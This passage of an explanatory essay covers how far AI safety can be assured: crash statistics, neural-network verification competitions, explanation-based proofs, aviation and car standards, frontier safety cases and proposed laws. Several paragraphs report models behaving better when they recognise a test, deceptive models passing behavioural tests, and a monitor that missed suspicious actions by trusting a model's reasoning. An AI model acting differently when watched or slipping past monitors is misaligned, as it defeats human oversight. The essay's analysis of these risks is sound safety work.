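Modest levels can still be useful. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to June 2026 and found that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the comparison is fair, it is a good reason to prefer such a car for an ordinary journey, even without any explanation of the networks in it.

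The figure is less informative about rarer events. Even if those 270 million miles had included no fatal crash, the 3/n rule would only put the rate below one in 90 million miles, which is close to the average for all driving in the United States. A good average also doesn't rule out strange behaviour in unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, so a thousand of them in the same situation are not a thousand independent trials. Part of the record also comes from older versions of the software.

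Language models are harder to test in this way because a subtly misleading answer may be harder to recognise than a crash. The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker looks for the worst possible input, and a model may behave differently in tests if it can distinguish them from real use. Even if three million test conversations without a failure showed that fewer than one in a million goes wrong, a service that handles a billion conversations could still have up to 1,000 failures.

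### Proving something about every input

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value that each step of the network could produce. Suppose that x1 in the counting network is between 0.9 and 1, and x2 is between 0 and 0.1:

x1 + x2 is between 0.9 and 1.1

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is between 0.9 and 1.1

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is between 0 and 0.1

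y = h1 − 2·h2 is between 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1

This proves that the output stays between 0.7 and 1.1 for infinitely many inputs. The true range is narrower, from 0.9 to 1. The lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which never occur together. When h2 is 0.1, h1 is 1.1.

The slack accumulates in deeper networks. Suppose we feed the output into a copy of the network whose other input is always 0, then feed that copy's output into another, and so on. The copies pass on any value between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the true range stays the same, but the calculated bounds get wider:

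| Networks in a row | Calculated bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Better methods keep track of how the neurons vary together. Let s stand for x1 + x2. In this range h1 is exactly s, and h2 always lies between two straight lines:

0.5·(s − 1) ≤ h2 ≤ 0.5·(s − 1) + 0.05

If we substitute these into y = s − 2·h2, s cancels out, and the bounds are exactly 0.9 and 1. The upper bound depends on the slope of the lower line. A slope of 0 or 1 would also be valid but would give an upper bound of 1.1, so some tools search for good slopes automatically. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools separately consider the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off. Each split can double the number of cases, which is the practical effect of the worst-case difficulty described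 earlier (NP-completeness).

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines all of these techniques. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

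| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

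Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of the original proof attempts took days or never finished, but the tool now settles all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some properties tested on VGG-16, a large network, allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain attention, which is harder to bound than ReLU. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the designers of the vision transformer test left out properties that a basic method could easily prove.

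A lower-ranked tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, including the 77 that the winner could not settle. These reports are weak evidence that the properties hold, because the designers had also removed most properties with known counterexamples, so a wrongly reported proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track.

Verification tools can themselves have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. Proofs can also differ from what the computer does, because many assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

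Even a correct proof may cover less than a user would expect. For an image classifier, it usually shows that small changes to a particular picture don't change the label. It doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to other pictures. Accurate networks can also fail such tests. Two of the three traffic sign networks were over 95% accurate on German signs, yet the winning tool disproved most of the properties and proved none.

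Language models with over 100 million parameters are near the limit of what researchers have tried. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and checks whether its next token stays the same under tiny changes to the vectors that represent the text. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. However, its error bound includes a safety factor of 2 that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but they needed the larger factor to eliminate false certificates. With it, they found none among 150 samples of text. By the 3/n rule, up to 2% of samples could still receive a false certificate, so the guarantee depends partly on testing.

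### What the proof would have to say

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, which is difficult to write for anything that depends on meaning. One of the sentence classifiers in the competition detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. To describe every way of asking this question, its developers generated rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all of them. The tool then checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

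The box only approximates the sentence's meaning. It can leave out valid rewordings and include points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could produce.

"The model does not deceive" is harder still to specify. Suppose a model tells a user that a backup has finished. The statement is honest if the model has good evidence for it. If the backup failed, the statement could be a mistake or a lie, depending on what information the model had. The words are the same in every case, so a rule about the output can't distinguish the cases. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a network's safety depends on how it computes as well as on what it outputs.

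Researchers could instead try to prove a rule about the activations, for example that the model never asserts something it represents as false. They would have to specify which activations represent falsehood and show that they do so for every relevant input. A formal proof of honesty would therefore need much of the explanation that researchers don't yet have.

### Proofs that use an explanation

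Gross and colleagues showed how an explanation can shorten a proof, using small transformers that choose the largest of four numbers. Their first step relied only on the models' design. Because the single attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the list, they could prove that a model handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, each with at most three different numbers. There are only 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose three numbers from the 64 in the range, compared with 16.8 million possible lists. They then used the finding that position hardly matters to assume the worst about the order of the numbers instead of checking every order.

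To shorten the proof further, they used the finding that larger numbers get more attention, which let them assume the worst about all the much smaller numbers at once. They also bounded different parts of the model separately, which created the same problem as interval arithmetic. Suppose one part contributes k to a score and another contributes −k, where k is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. If we know that the second part depends mainly on k, we can include this dependence when bounding the first part, which removes most of the slack. In one of the shorter proofs, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from about 35% to 70% with roughly the same amount of computation.

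Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some of their proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of the numbers. This assumption was approximately true for every model, and the guarantees tended to be stronger for models where it was more accurate, even when the proofs were equally long.

Their main obstacle was small errors that nobody could explain. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, worst-case proofs about large models might remain out of reach even if researchers understood every important mechanism.

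*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses verification tools to find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs, or while the activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. This is a much stronger test than the usual check on a limited number of inputs, but it is restricted to models that the verification tools can handle.

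For language models, He and colleagues examined what it takes to certify a claim about a mechanism. Ten training runs of one language model produced networks that were about equally accurate, but some did a task with one attention head, others with two, and others with at least three. A certificate for one network may therefore not apply to another trained in the same way. The researchers also found that estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold in the claim. An auditor testing the claim that a head accounts for at least 80% of an effect needs far more data if the true figure is 79% than if it is 50%.

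Another approach estimates a network's average output rather than guaranteeing its worst-case behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this from the network's weights instead of running it on many inputs. A method like this might eventually estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in any test, and help train models that avoid it. So far it has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights. The paper suggests treating a trained network's weights as part structure and part randomness, but leaves this to future work.

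### What aviation and car standards accept instead

Aviation regulators are trying to certify narrow machine-learning systems without a full explanation of the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean developed an approach called learning assurance, and EASA (2021) describes its "W-shaped" process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for preparing the data and for training and checking the model. Instead of tracing each requirement to its code, engineers have to show that the data cover the intended operating conditions and that the trained model performs well enough. They then check the model again on the aircraft's hardware to make sure the guarantees obtained during development still hold.

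Explanation is still part of certification, and according to Aviation Today (2021), the agency's report defines its role for the different people involved. A pilot may need to know when to distrust a warning, and an investigator may need records of what the system detected before an accident, but neither needs to know what every neuron does.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Where developers cannot explain the network as fully as they would like, the guidance lets them reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by monitoring the network or limiting its authority. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on more formal specifications. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which is also about the development process.

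In the car industry, developers following ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) write an assurance argument, which sets out why the system is safe enough and links each claim to evidence. The evidence can include data quality, test results, the design of the surrounding system and monitoring after release.

Formal verification can contribute to such arguments. Collins Aerospace proposed the competition's networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts, partly to help show that a network has no unintended functions. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the sensor readings do. Engineers can specify such properties because the task is narrow and they know roughly what a sensible answer looks like. A developer of a general chatbot can't write a comparable list of operating conditions and acceptable answers.

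### What developers and lawmakers ask of frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have borrowed the idea of an assurance argument, which they usually call a safety case. They can argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable. Analysis of a model's internals is most relevant to the third, because a model could behave well in tests for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

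Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with that model in September 2025, shows how such analysis can help. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This revealed that ordinary test results might slightly overstate how well the model behaves. The analysis could not show that the model was safe, and the card combined it with many behavioural tests.

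In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and sets a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He wants this mainly because a deceptive model might show no sign of deception in its behaviour during testing.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda accepts that this is a serious weakness of behavioural tests but argues that interpretability has serious weaknesses too. Current interpretability methods leave out part of what a model does, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda expects neither approach to become highly reliable soon and recommends using both, along with other safeguards.

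The evidence since then favours Nanda on reliability. In the blind trial of neuron readings described earlier, the auditor was right 75% of the time about models with a planted fault. That accuracy is very useful for finding problems but far too low to certify that a model has none. The 3/n rule also applies to detectors. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of deceptive models, researchers would need to test it on about 300 models known to be deceptive, and it would have to catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to models that deceive in similar ways.

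Several safeguards can fail together, which is the problem Butler and Finelli found with voting programs. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. Harm would get through in one task out of 100,000, but only if the monitor's miss rate is no higher for the attempts this model actually makes. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a monitor missed most of the suspicious actions because it accepted the model's own mistaken reasoning. Looking at activations could add a more independent check if they reveal something that the written reasoning does not.

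Current law doesn't require developers to explain models at the level of neurons or circuits. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act also entitles people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation may be able to give this explanation without knowing how the network works inside.

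*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. None is law. All three would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties. Liability could give companies a reason to look for faults that the required evaluations miss. Officials deciding whether to approve a model would still have to judge how far to trust clean test results.
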